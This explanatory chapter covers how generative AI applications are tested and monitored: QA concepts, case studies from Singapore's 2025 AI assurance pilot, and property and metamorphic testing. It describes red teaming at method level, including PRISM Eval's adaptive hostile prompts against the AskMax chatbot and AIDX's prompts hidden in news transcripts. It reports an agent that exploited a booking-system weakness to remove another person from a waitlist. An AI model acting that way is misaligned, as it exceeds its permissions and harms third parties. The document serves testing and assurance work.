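# Testing and monitoring generative AI systems in professional practice

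## What software quality assurance assumes, and what generative AI changes

Generative AI systems use large models that have learned patterns from examples to produce text, images or other content on request. Organisations now build these models into products that answer customers, summarise files or draft letters, and they have to test whether the products work, both before release and while people are using them. Software engineers do this kind of testing as part of software quality assurance, and many of their methods still work for products that contain a generative model. Other methods don't work because they rely on assumptions about programs that are not true of generative models.

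### How testers check an ordinary program

An airline might have a refund calculator on its website. The customer picks a fare type and a cancellation time, and the program shows the refund. Someone at the airline has written a *specification*, a document that sets out what the program must do. For example, a customer who cancels a flexible fare at least 24 hours before departure gets back the ticket price minus a €50 fee, and a customer who cancels later gets nothing.

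A tester derives *test cases* from the specification, each with an input and an expected output. A €300 ticket cancelled 30 hours ahead should give a refund of €250, and one cancelled 23 hours ahead should give nothing. The tester will also try exactly 24 hours, where programmers tend to make mistakes. The *test oracle* is whatever the tester uses to decide whether an output is correct, which in this case is the written rule and a subtraction.

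SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, the testing chapter of a standard guide to software engineering, defines testing as checking for expected behaviour on a finite set of test cases, which the tester selects from a usually infinite range of inputs. How much the tests reveal therefore depends heavily on which cases the tester selects. The selection is usually measured by its *coverage*, which is the share of the program's lines that the tests run, or the share of the written requirements that at least one test checks.

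Suppose the calculator refuses the refund at exactly 24 hours. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the entry-level syllabus of an international board that certifies software testers, distinguishes between errors, defects and failures. The programmer made an error (typing "more than" for "at least"), the error left a defect in the code, and the defect causes a failure whenever a customer cancels at that moment. The team reproduces the failure, finds the defect and repairs it. Then they rerun the failed test to confirm the repair, and the older tests to check that the repair broke nothing else. Tests that a team reruns after each change to check for such breakage are called *regression tests*. Teams automate them because they run them so often.

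This is mostly *verification*, which means checking that the system meets its specified requirements. *Validation* means checking that it meets its users' needs in the setting where they use it. The calculator could pass every test and still be useless if most customers don't know their fare type. ISTQB calls it a fallacy to believe that a program without known defects will succeed. It lists this fallacy alongside the older warning that testing can show that defects are present but never that they are absent.

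According to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, software teams were converging on DevOps by 2008. DevOps joins development to operations, with automated tests on every change and monitoring after release. MLOps later extended this approach to machine-learning models, and firms have since proposed "LLMOps" and "AgentOps" for generative systems.

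### The parts of a generative AI application

Now the airline replaces the calculator with a refund assistant. Customers type questions in their own words, and the assistant answers from the airline's policy pages. It handles 20,000 conversations a day. The airline is invented, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong fare advice from its website chatbot.

The assistant is a *generative AI application*, a product built around a generative model that also includes instructions, data sources, tools and filters. The *developer* is the organisation that trains the underlying model, and the *deployer* is the organisation that puts the application into use, whether or not it built the application. The airline is a deployer and, like most deployers, rents its model from a developer over the internet.

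| Part | What it does in the refund assistant | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes the answers | The developer |
| System instructions | Standing text that goes to the model with every question: tone, limits, what to do when unsure | The airline |
| Retrieved documents | Policy pages that a search step finds and adds to the question | The airline, though often a different department |
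| Tools | Look up a booking, open a refund claim | The airline and its booking-system supplier |
| Filters | Block abusive questions and forbidden answers | The airline, the developer and any company that hosts the model |
| User interface | The chat window on the website | The airline |

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, sort the parts of an LLM application into three layers. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of generative model that produces text.) The outer shell holds the interfaces, the tool connections and the code that retries failed requests. The middle layer combines instructions, documents and earlier turns of the conversation into the *prompt*, the complete text that goes to the model. The model itself is the core. The layers become less predictable toward the core. The old testing methods apply unchanged in the shell. For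 example, a tester can check that the booking lookup returns the right booking, or that the chat window works under heavy use. But a fault in one layer can also cause errors in another. If the code that cuts policy pages into passages drops the table containing a fee, the prompt will lack that fee, and the answer may be wrong even though the model worked as well as usual.

### Which assumptions fail

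No document describes a good answer to every refund question. The airline has policy pages for customers and perhaps two pages of system instructions to be polite, quote only the policy and promise nothing. Neither covers whether to mention vouchers to a customer who asked for cash, or how to reply to someone who reports a death in the family without asking a question.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how models handle requirements that a prompt leaves out. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including travel advice, wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, and checked the outputs against all of them. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The figure was 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances, as nearly all refund rules do. Unstated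 requirements were also more likely to suffer when a newer version of a model replaced an older one. Performance on 5.9% of them fell by more than 20%, almost twice the share among stated requirements.

One remedy is to write down every requirement, but performance fell by as much as 19% as the list grew. The models tested dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest filled more gaps than the weakest, so current models probably do better on the 41.1%. Better models seem less likely to fix the fragility, because it arises from each new model having different defaults from the last. The airline can at least write down the *intended use*, meaning the tasks, users and conditions for which it offers the assistant, along with the assistant's stated limits.

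Even where the policy is clear, more than one output can be right. If a customer writes that the airline cancelled a flight and asks for a refund, the assistant could reasonably agree and link to the form, explain the choice between a refund and a new booking, or ask which flight it was. An automated test usually compares the actual output with an expected one, and an exact comparison would reject every good answer that was worded differently. Code can still act as the oracle for parts of an answer, such as by checking a stated amount against the fare rules. To score the rest, the airline needs *ground truth*, which is a set of reference answers or labels, usually set by human experts. It may also use a *model judge*, a language model that grades the application's outputs.

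Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed research that uses language models as test oracles for software generally, and found that just over half of the oracles reached a verdict without any specification. They propose asking what one would cite to defend an oracle's verdict. For the refund assistant, the best answer is a sentence on a policy page, though there may be nothing to cite for questions of tone.

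The same question can also get a different answer on the next run. This *non-determinism* comes partly from deliberate randomness in word choice and partly from the hardware. According to *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025), outputs can differ even at the setting that should remove the randomness, and slightly rewording a question can reverse the answer. Ordinary software is not perfectly repeatable either, as SWEBOK notes of complex systems, but engineers can usually treat the variation as a minor problem to contain. With generative AI, passing a test once is little evidence that the system is reliable. Suppose the assistant gets any given question wrong one time in 200. At one question per conversation, it gives 100 wrong answers a day, yet a tester who asks the same question ten times has about a 95% chance of seeing no error.

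The old calculator accepted a handful of fare types and a number of hours, so a tester could cover its rules with a few dozen cases. Customers can type anything into the assistant, including typing errors, three questions in one, a pasted email from a travel agent, or a complaint whose meaning depends on what they wrote five messages earlier. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) calls this the "input explosion problem". Code coverage doesn't show how much of this range has been tested, because a question about a cancelled flight and a question about a dead passenger's ticket run through much the same code. Ten questions might cover nearly all the code but leave most of what customers ask about untested.

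Testers commonly widen the range of cases they test in two ways. In *simulation testing*, they run the application on many invented but realistic cases, including rare ones. In *red teaming*, they deliberately try to make the system fail or misbehave, for instance by trying to get the assistant to promise a refund that the policy forbids.

Even if the airline has done all this and is satisfied, it doesn't own the model, and the model can change. Ordinary software also depends on other people's components, but those usually have version numbers, and a team decides when to move to a new version. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li argue in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) that a rented model's behaviour can change while the name and address of the service stay the same. They cite a 2025 report by the developer Anthropic on three faults in its own service, one of which misrouted up to 16% of one model's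 requests.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine developers on what outsiders can learn about such changes. All nine offered versioned model names, and five documented how to fix an application to one version, but none published anything that would let an outsider verify that the current model is the one in the developer's published test results. DeepSeek kept one model name for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten releases. The scores are based on public documents, so they measure disclosure, not how often models change unannounced. One rater assigned them, and a second author audited the evidence. Fixing the version helps the airline, but the developer can still alter filters, routing or hidden instructions around the model. ISTQB treats an updated AI system as a new system that needs a fresh round of testing, so the airline may be running a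 new system without knowing it.

*Drift* is the general term for this problem, a change over time in inputs, model or surroundings that alters how well an application works. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that has listed non-stop flights first for months, as instructed, and after a quiet model update sometimes doesn't. No error message appears, satisfaction scores fall, and it takes weeks for anyone to see why. The cause can be hard to identify even when people are looking for it. When Chishti and colleagues ran 25 prompts through several of Anthropic's models, a piece of database code from one model passed every test one day and failed one test the next. They suspect a silent change, but with so few runs it could as easily be ordinary variation, which they also list as a possible cause of such shifts. Either way, the company running the travel assistant will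 want a *release gate*, a set of results an application must reach before it may go live. It will also want to repeat those checks after go-live, even though there is then no release to hold back.

Finally, generative AI complicates repair. An ordinary program often halts with an error message at the point of failure, but a model that works through a task in several steps can fail silently (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). For example, a customer might ask about a refund for an infant. If the assistant drops the word "infant" when it turns the question into a search query, the search could return the adult policy, which the assistant then quotes accurately. The customer gets a fluent but wrong answer, and there is no defective line of code to find, because the same code ran in every other conversation that day.

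The airline can examine the *trace*, the stored record of each step the application took to produce an output. Debugging then means finding the step that caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step, *e*, whose error ultimately causes the failure, and scores a diagnostic method by the probability that it identifies *e* correctly. In the infant case, *e* is the rewriting of the question, two steps before anything a customer could notice. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* reports that even leading models located the faulty step poorly on one benchmark for this task. Once the airline has found the step, the most likely repair is a new sentence in the system instructions, which then goes into all 20,000 of the next day's conversations.

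Newcomers to testing generative AI tend to improvise. *Testing the Untestable* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) examines 99 reports by software engineering students from 21 teams that had each built an application on a language model. The students most often tested by hand, trying inputs with some goal in mind, and next most often tried things without a plan. Fewer wrote automated tests, and those checked the code around the model. The students were undergraduates, so the study is weak evidence of how banks or hospitals test, but their course had taught them formal testing techniques.

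### What the airline should do first

Professionals hold four views on how to do better. The views are compatible in principle, but a team has a budget and a launch date, and professionals disagree about what it should work on in the first month.

If the job is still software testing, the airline starts with its refund rules. It writes them as test cases, uses code to check what it can (amounts, deadlines, links), and reruns all the tests whenever anyone changes the instructions, the documents or the model. People who see the job as statistical measurement would distrust a hand-picked list. They would first draw a random sample of real customer questions and have refund staff decide the correct answers. They would then run an *evaluation*, a measured test on a set of tasks with a scoring rule, with several runs per question. This would give the airline an error rate with a margin of uncertainty.

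Advocates of monitoring expect both exercises to miss what customers will actually do. They would release the assistant early to a small share of customers, such as 2% (400 conversations a day). They would store every trace and have staff read a sample each morning.

The fourth view concerns who does the checking. The airline and the vendor that sold it the assistant both want to launch, so both have a reason to interpret the results favorably. The first step in this view is to write down the intended use and hire an outside tester to examine the assistant against it. This is part of *assurance*, the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system can be trusted for a stated use. Assurance can end in *certification*, a statement by an outside body that a person, process or product meets a standard. To judge the outside body itself, the airline can look for *accreditation*,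 official recognition that a body is competent to test or certify.

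## How seventeen working applications were tested in Singapore's 2025 pilot

In early 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), organised the Global AI Assurance Pilot. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the pilot paired 17 organisations that had real AI products with 16 firms that specialise in testing AI. The 17 had to decide what to test first, and the specialist firms did the testing. About half of the participating organisations were in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including France, the UK and the US. Participants signed up in February, tested in March and April, and presented what they had learned in May, according to the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot*.

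Each application had to contain at least one large language model, or a model that also handles images or sound. It had to be live or being prepared for launch, which excluded prototypes. Testers had to examine the whole application, not only the model inside it, and run technical tests rather than check whether the deployer had followed its own procedures. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that had built or deployed the application.

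Nine of the applications were in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve served the deployer's own staff or specialists, and five served the public. In twelve, a person reviewed the output before it was used. The most common tasks were summarising (15 applications), answering from retrieved documents (13) and extracting data from free text (12). The pilot therefore provides evidence mostly about office tools with human oversight. Assistants that talk directly to customers, like the airline's, were in the minority.

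### The four choices

The AI Verify Foundation breaks the design of a test into four choices. A team could pick several options for each, so the counts add up to more than 17.

| Choice | What the team decides | Number of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | What could go wrong that matters here | Inaccuracy 15; breach of rules specific to the use 9; unsafe content 9; damage to reputation 5; unfair bias 5; security 3; improper disclosure of data 3; too little transparency 1 |
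| Metric | Which number stands for the risk | Different for nearly every project |
| Test data | What to feed the application | Simulation 10; data made for the application 9; red teaming 7; public benchmarks 5 |
| Grader | Who or what scores the output | Human review 13 or 14; model judge 13 or 14; rules in code 9 or 10; text-similarity measures 5; smaller models 4 |

Choosing the risks took longer than many teams expected, because public lists of AI risks are long and few include guidance on which risks apply to a given product. Some teams started from a complete list and rated every entry. PwC and the bank Standard Chartered did this for a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients, where the bank might have to show a regulator how it chose. Others started by asking what would hurt the deployer and its users. Fourtitude, which makes a chatbot for public agencies and utilities in Malaysia,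 worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities. The team behind Checkmate, a service that checks suspicious messages, worried that scammers would get it to label a fraudulent message as genuine. The foundation considers the second approach faster, but the deployer may later have to justify what it left out.

Testers then used metrics to measure their concerns. MIND Interview, whose software screens job candidates, used impact ratios, which divide the share of one group that the software recommends by the share of the group it recommends most often. If it recommends 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. To test consistency, Standard Chartered generated several emails from the same inputs and measured how close they were in meaning. Because consistent drafts could all repeat the same mistake, the bank also measured how often the drafts contained made-up information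 or contradicted the facts.

Two metrics with the same name can measure different things. "Faithfulness" can mean that the source documents support everything in an answer, or only that nothing in the answer contradicts them. If the refund assistant promises the money within five days and the policy pages don't mention timing, the answer fails under the first definition but passes under the second. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *HTX x Knovel* (2025), the testing firm Knovel had trouble with this distinction when it tested a productivity assistant for HTX, Singapore's home-affairs technology agency. The models often drew conclusions from the material they were given instead of quoting it, which made it hard to separate useful inference from fabrication.

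For general risks such as toxic language, teams used public benchmarks (standard sets of questions with a scoring method). No benchmark could check answers drawn from a company's internal documents, so testers used past cases or had a model write questions from the documents. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025) reports that the firm AIDX, which tested a health chatbot for the Singapore agency Synapxe, found fixed test sets inadequate for an application whose context keeps changing. Simulation was one alternative. The firm Resaro, for example, took 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant and corrupted them by deleting values and inserting numerical and logical errors. The foundation's summary describes data made for the application as the most used kind, but its chart shows that one more project used simulation.

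The figures for graders don't agree either. The main report's table adds up to 14 projects with human review and 13 with a model judge, but its text reverses the two numbers, as does the web chapter, the AI Verify Foundation's *Risk Assessment and Test Design*. The difference of one project matters little. Most teams used both methods, partly because people had to check the model judges' scores.

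### Changi General Hospital

After a colonoscopy, a doctor has to decide when the patient should come back. A US guideline bases the interval on factors such as the number and size of the polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, built an application that reads the colonoscopy report and the lab's tissue report and writes a summary with a recommendation. The hospital hoped to eventually use it at scale without someone checking every summary.

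The hospital had been scoring the summaries with an off-the-shelf metric and wasn't sure that the scores matched its doctors' judgement. Such a metric may give every key claim equal weight, so a summary with the wrong number of polyps could score well even though a doctor would reject it.

SoftServe, the testing firm, broke the output into parts that ordinary code could check. As the AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes, the hospital changed its prompt so that the application also listed eight key facts in a fixed format. Its experts supplied the correct facts and recommendations for about 100 anonymised past reports, and SoftServe wrote the guideline's decision tree as a Python program. The scripts then checked four things:

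1. whether the extracted facts matched the experts' facts;
2. whether the extracted facts were consistent with each other (a patient with no adenomas, a common type of polyp, can't have a largest adenoma of 8 mm);
3. whether the recommendation matched the experts' recommendation;
4. whether the recommendation was consistent with the guideline.

The scores are confidential, but the hospital and SoftServe released some observations. The most useful is that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. Suppose a patient has many polyps, one of them large, and either finding calls for an early return. If the application misreads the size, the number of polyps still leads to the right interval. A tester who looked only at the recommendation would count this as a pass, but the same error could lead to the wrong interval for a patient whose only finding is one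 large polyp. SoftServe also said the hospital might have fitted its prompt too closely to the examples it had.

The test oracle had gaps. The Python program lacked some of the guideline's rarer cases. A planned fifth check, on whether the experts' answers were consistent, didn't take place during the pilot, so some apparent errors could have been the experts' mistakes. The case study reports that extracting one fact at a time was much more accurate than extracting all eight together, but the facts extracted one at a time appear to be the experts' reference set, which would be more accurate by definition.

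The work took about 30 hours, so a hospital department could repeat it. The team thought 100 reports were too few to capture how much such documents vary, and suggested using about 1,000 to estimate accuracy in real use.

Checking intermediate steps in this way suits tasks that include a written rule. The airline could first check whether the assistant identified the fare type and cancellation time, and then whether the amount follows from the fee table. Testers can also score search steps separately. Unique, which makes an assistant for investment research, used *mean reciprocal rank*. For each question, the tester finds the position *r* of the first relevant passage in the search results, and then averages 1/*r* over all questions. A question scores 1 if that passage is in first place and 1/3 if it is in third. A low average would suggest a problem in the search step before anyone had read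 an answer.

### Changi Airport

AskMax, the public chatbot of Singapore's Changi Airport, answers questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. A filter screens each question, a search step finds airport information, a model writes the reply, and a final check reviews it. Of the 17 applications, AskMax is the most similar to the airline's refund assistant. Two firms tested it, and the AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) covers both firms' tests.

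PRISM Eval, from Paris, did the red teaming. Its software writes a hostile prompt and uses the reply to adjust the next one. It sent AskMax about 27,000 prompts in six categories, including hate, illegal activities and disinformation. A model judge scored each reply from −2 (complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. PRISM Eval reports the average number of steps an attacker needs to get a bad answer. More steps mean the chatbot is harder to attack, but the industry has no agreed figure for how many are enough, so the airport had to judge the result by its own expectations. PRISM Eval also compared AskMax with language models on their own, but the comparison is loose because AskMax combines its model with filters and documents.

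A chatbot that refused every question would get the best possible score on this scale but would not help travellers. The other firm, Guardrails AI of San Francisco, therefore measured wrongful refusals as well as invented facts and toxic language. It defined typical users, or *personas*, with the airport's business staff and had a model generate conversations for them, including odd ones that are rare in real records. For each topic, it ran about 100 multi-turn conversations on a copy of the chatbot with a snapshot of the airport's live information.

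Each of the three risks had its own automated grader. One split replies into separate claims and looked for support for each claim in the airport's information. Another was a public model for detecting toxic language. The last flagged refusals, and the main report gives the metric:

wrongful refusal rate = refused requests that AskMax should have answered ÷ all refused requests

"Should have answered" means that the request was within the chatbot's job and the answer was in its documents. The rate is the share of refusals that were wrong. If a chatbot refuses 40 of 1,000 requests, 10 of them wrongly, its rate is 25%, though it wrongly refuses only 1% of all requests. If the airport then tightened the filter and the chatbot refused 200 of 1,000, 30 of them wrongly, the rate would fall to 15% even though wrongful refusals had tripled. The airport would therefore want to see the number of wrongful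 refusals too.

Guardrails AI had to adjust its graders over three or four rounds before they matched the criteria it had agreed with the airport. Its reviewers then checked a sample from every topic. The team changed its priorities halfway through after noticing recurring patterns in the conversations.

The red teaming alone took about 50 hours at the airport, another 50 at PRISM Eval, and roughly a week for the chatbot's developer, who had to connect the two systems. During the pilot, PRISM Eval upgraded its platform, which broke the existing test scripts.

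### What the testing cost, and what nobody outside knows

The AI Verify Foundation reports that most testers used a few hundred test cases, while PRISM Eval and one other firm used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. Testers spent much of that time deciding what to test and how. Guardrails AI considers about 10,000 cases per risk necessary to catch very rare failures, far more than most testers used.

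Thirteen of the 17 projects had difficulty finding or generating suitable test data. Banks and insurers restrict access to their data. The hospital had plenty of records, but its experts had to label them before a script could use them. Recordings of live use weren't an option during the pilot, and many applications don't keep detailed enough traces. Other obstacles were less common: slow or restricted access to the application (5 projects), confidentiality (5), no view of the steps inside the application (4), too little of the experts' time (4), and results that changed from run to run (3). The last figure is surprisingly low for generative AI, perhaps because few teams had time to repeat their tests often enough to notice changes.

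The pilot's main limit is that its organisers, IMDA and the foundation, didn't ask for the test results and never saw them, which probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals. The pilot is therefore good evidence of how professionals test, but almost no evidence of how well the applications worked. An outsider can't tell how many of the 17 would have passed a release gate, whether any deployer withdrew its product, or which methods found the most faults. Ten projects used simulation, for example, but the pilot doesn't show whether it found more faults than a well-chosen list of past cases would have. Several of the testing firms also wrote parts of the main report, and they sell the methods they recommend there.

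### After the pilot

The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants asked for more training, better tools, accreditation of testers, and standards that would lead different testers of the same system to the same result. IMDA had already drafted a guide, which The Straits Times reported was open for public comment until 25 June 2025. The draft covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and adversarial prompts. After comments from more than 60 companies, IMDA published the first full version, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, in January 2026, adding bias in decision making to the risks. It offers two tests for bias: comparing outcomes across groups, and changing only one attribute of a case, such as a job applicant's sex, to see whether the decision changes.

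The kit is voluntary. A team first picks the risks to test for and sets a passing mark for each. It then tests the application's outputs and, where needed, its components, and compares the results with the marks. The team can test a component by running it alone, or by removing it and seeing how the application changes. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more prompts covering rare cases where the stakes are higher. It also recommends several runs to see how much the results vary. IMDA doesn't set a universal passing mark, because a diagnosis tool has to be more accurate than an enquiry desk, so a team in the airport's position in 2026 still has to choose its own.

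The pilot continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened on 7 July 2025 according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The sandbox is a matching and guidance scheme, and participants still test on their own systems. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) required applicants to bring something the pilot had not covered, such as a new industry or type of risk. The organisers planned to pay part of the testers' fees and offered no certification.

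The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. The newest group had 13 cases, so the total seems to include the pilot's 17. The foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) includes a case from Changi General Hospital, which returned to test a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment guidelines. Results stay confidential in the sandbox too, unless the participants agree to share them with a regulator.

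The engineering group ST Engineering brought AGILTrust, which helps analysts detect misinformation and predicts how people will react to a piece of media. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AGILTrust*, standard safety tests were a poor fit because they look for openly harmful content, while the company was worried about alarmist or slanted analysis. ST Engineering spent about seven days defining what counted as unacceptable and gathering examples. The testing firm AIDX then hid its test prompts inside neutral news transcripts and compared two commercial filters by the share of cases that triggered none of the defined risks. In all, ST Engineering spent 18 days and AIDX 29, much more than a typical pilot project. AIDX had no access to the application's inner steps, so when AGILTrust returned a refusal or a blank analysis, AIDX couldn't always tell whether the model, the surrounding code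 or the filter was responsible. The hospital's way of testing would have made the cause easier to find.

Only three of the pilot's applications used a model to direct an *agent*, a system that carries out tasks with tools and little supervision. In October 2026 IMDA released a second starter kit for testing agents, drawing partly on the sandbox. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the kit's four steps as identifying risks, designing tests, analysing results and logs, and monitoring and retesting. IMDA released the kit on the same day it named the first five accredited testing firms, all of which had taken part in the pilot.

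Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that testers of agents check the outcome, the tools the agent used, the information it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent in Australia that was supposed to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the user had a booking could have missed the removal.

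## The view that generative AI can be tested as software

In the Singapore pilot, Changi General Hospital and its testing firm checked an AI application mostly with ordinary scripts. Engineers who treat generative AI as software want teams to do this wherever they can. They accept that a model's answers vary, but they argue that the model is only one part of the product, and that a team that looks only at the model will miss faults that are easier to find and fix.

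### Where the faults are

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured how much of an application depends on its model. They took ten widely used open-source agents, traced where the model's output goes in the code, and counted the lines it affects. On average, the output affected 22% of the lines, ranging from 9% in SWE-agent, which repairs software, to 43% in the coding assistant Aider. The other lines handle tasks such as loading settings and connecting to services, and a tester can treat them like any other program. The affected lines contain a larger share of the branches (32%), where a program takes one path or another, probably because the code has to handle different replies differently.

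Many faults arise where the code and the model meet. *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (2024) identified 546 integration defects in 100 projects that combined a language model with document search, and 77% of the projects had more than three types of defect. The defects were in the document database, the code that builds the prompt, the surrounding software, and the system that runs it all. *LIDL* (2026) lists similar problems, including replies in the wrong format, tool calls with wrong parameters, and faulty access controls. The refund assistant's search index could still contain last year's fees, or its booking tool could open another customer's record, and a better model would fix neither problem. However, the 2024 study looked only for integration defects, so it can't show what share of all wrong answers they cause.

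The student teams that Magalhaes and colleagues studied in 2025 built products such as meal planners and wardrobe organisers. Some of the faults they met were in their own code. One application crashed on a duplicate database key, and one student reported that it took several hours to get a test tool to load the key for the model service. Other faults came from the model, such as invented ingredients in a recipe, or very different output after a small change to the prompt. Teams often started by ruling out errors in their own code, even when the model seemed to be at fault. That didn't help much with invented content, which they mostly found by hand. The researchers grouped the faults without counting them, so the study doesn't show which kind is more common.

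Ma and colleagues proposed in 2025 which of the old methods to keep. They sort the difficulties of testing these applications into six groups and offer four strategies:

- **Retain** the existing tests for code, connections and speed in the outer shell.
- **Translate** methods whose purpose still makes sense. For example, a regression test would check for consistent behaviour instead of identical output. They suggest giving a code-writing model 100 differently worded descriptions of the same function and requiring at least 95% of the results to work.
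- **Integrate** methods from AI research, such as hostile prompts, where software testing has no equivalent.
- **Extend** testing into live use, for faults that appear only there.

They ran no experiment, so their proposal is a plan of work and not evidence that the plan succeeds.

### Testing the code around the model

A *unit test* checks one small piece of code on its own. To test the code that reads the model's replies, the tester replaces the model with a *fake*, a short program that returns whatever reply the tester wrote. In the refund assistant, the model requests a booking by sending the booking's reference number in a fixed format. The tester can make the fake send a valid number, then one with a digit missing, then two at once, and check what the code does each time. These tests are fast, incur no model fees and should give the same result on every run.

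A *contract test* checks that two parts of the application agree on the data they exchange, such as its required fields and their format. Fakes must follow these contracts too. One of the tests that Xiong and colleagues generated omitted a field that the code requires, then falsely reported a bug when the code failed.

To see how well the agents' existing tests worked, Xiong and colleagues planted small errors in the code that depends on the model and counted how many made a test fail. On average, the tests caught 34% of the errors. They caught 71% in Kimi Code, whose developers maintain a reusable set of fakes, and 4% in RD-Agent. The tests also ran fewer than half of the lines that depend on the model. Conventional testing methods can work on this code, but most of these teams use them sparingly.

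The researchers then built a tool that uses a language model to write tests that respect the contracts. It found 122 real bugs in current versions of the agents, for about $82 in model fees. Of these, 88 were new, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper came out. One was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser and is supposed to remove passwords and other secrets before saving a record of its actions. Without calling the agent's model, the test put an invented secret in a list inside another list, saved the record and found the secret still in the file, because the code didn't search nested lists.

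### Checking properties instead of exact text

When the real model writes the answer, the tester can write down *properties* that every acceptable answer must have, and check them with code. Suppose a customer asks what they would get back for a €300 flexible ticket, 30 hours before departure. The checks could be:

- the answer gives the refund as €250;
- the link leads to the airline's refund form;
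- any sentence quoted from the policy appears in the current policy pages;
- the answer contains no other customer's data;
- the assistant has not opened a refund claim, because the customer only asked a question.

A short answer and a chatty one can both pass. The last check examines the trace instead of the text, and would catch an assistant that gave the right answer and then took an unwanted action.

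Even the amount is hard to check with simple code, because a good answer might mention €300, €50 and €250, and the code can't identify which one is the refund. The airline could have the assistant return its ruling in fixed fields as well as in text, as the hospital did with its eight facts. The tester would then need to check that the text and the fields agree, since customers see only the text.

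Some of the students came up with a simple form of this method, in which tests checked the structure of an answer strictly and its content loosely. For qualities that code can't check, such as tone, Ma and colleagues suggest measuring similarity in meaning or using a model as a judge.

According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, general test tools such as PyTest have no built-in way to check outputs that vary between runs or the sequence of steps an agent took. The paper calls for checks on the results of repeated runs and a way to replay stored traces as regression tests. Until tools with these features mature, a team has to write its own rule for what counts as a pass, for example that the amount must be right in all of 20 runs.

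Software engineers are already familiar with *flaky* tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research that attributes 2–16% of test failures in large software projects to flakiness. Engineers normally treat a flaky test as a defect to remove, but variation is part of how an agent works, so its tests have to allow for it.

### Metamorphic testing

Property checks still require the tester to know something about the right answer. *Metamorphic testing* requires less knowledge because it compares a program's outputs for related inputs. For example, a tester checking a program that squares numbers may not know the square of 7,316, but knows that −7,316 must give the same result. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) traces the method to a 1998 report by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, and notes that Meta, Google and NASA have since used it.

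The rule that connects the inputs and outputs is a *metamorphic relation*. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as

R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here *f* is the system, x₁ is the *source input* and x₂ is the *follow-up input*, which the tester makes by changing x₁. The test fails if the inputs are related in the way R_i describes but the outputs are not related in the way R_o describes.

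For the refund assistant, the source input could be the request about the €300 ticket, 30 hours before departure. The tester changes one thing at a time:

| Change | What must happen to the ruling |
|---|---|
| The customer has a different name | It stays the same |
| The customer asks in other words | It stays the same |
| Departure is 20 hours away instead of 30 | The refund becomes a refusal |
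| The ticket cost €100 more | The refund rises by €100 |

To change the name, the tester edits the message and the booking record, and runs both versions. The test compares the rulings rather than the full replies, because the greetings will differ. To move the request past the deadline, the tester can leave the message unchanged and have a fake booking system return a later or earlier departure time. Everything else stays the same, so if the assistant still offers a refund at 20 hours, it has failed to apply the deadline. The tester should run each pair several times, since one changed ruling could be due to chance. The airline can apply the same four relations to thousands of old requests without asking staff to rule on any of them.

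But consistent answers can still be wrong. Suppose the assistant finds an outdated policy page and deducts €80 instead of €50. It would offer €220 on a €300 ticket and €320 on a €400 ticket, refuse everyone after the deadline, and treat all names alike. All four relations would hold, and every refund would be €30 too low.

Cho and colleagues measured how often this happens. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on three models, with tasks such as answering questions and judging sentiment. On average, 18% of the tests failed, but the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The researchers also had correct answers for the source inputs, so they could compare the two methods. In about 27% of tests, the relation held even though the source answer was wrong. In about 11%, the source answer was right but the relation failed,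 so a tester with only the correct answers would have seen no problem. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably fail less often.

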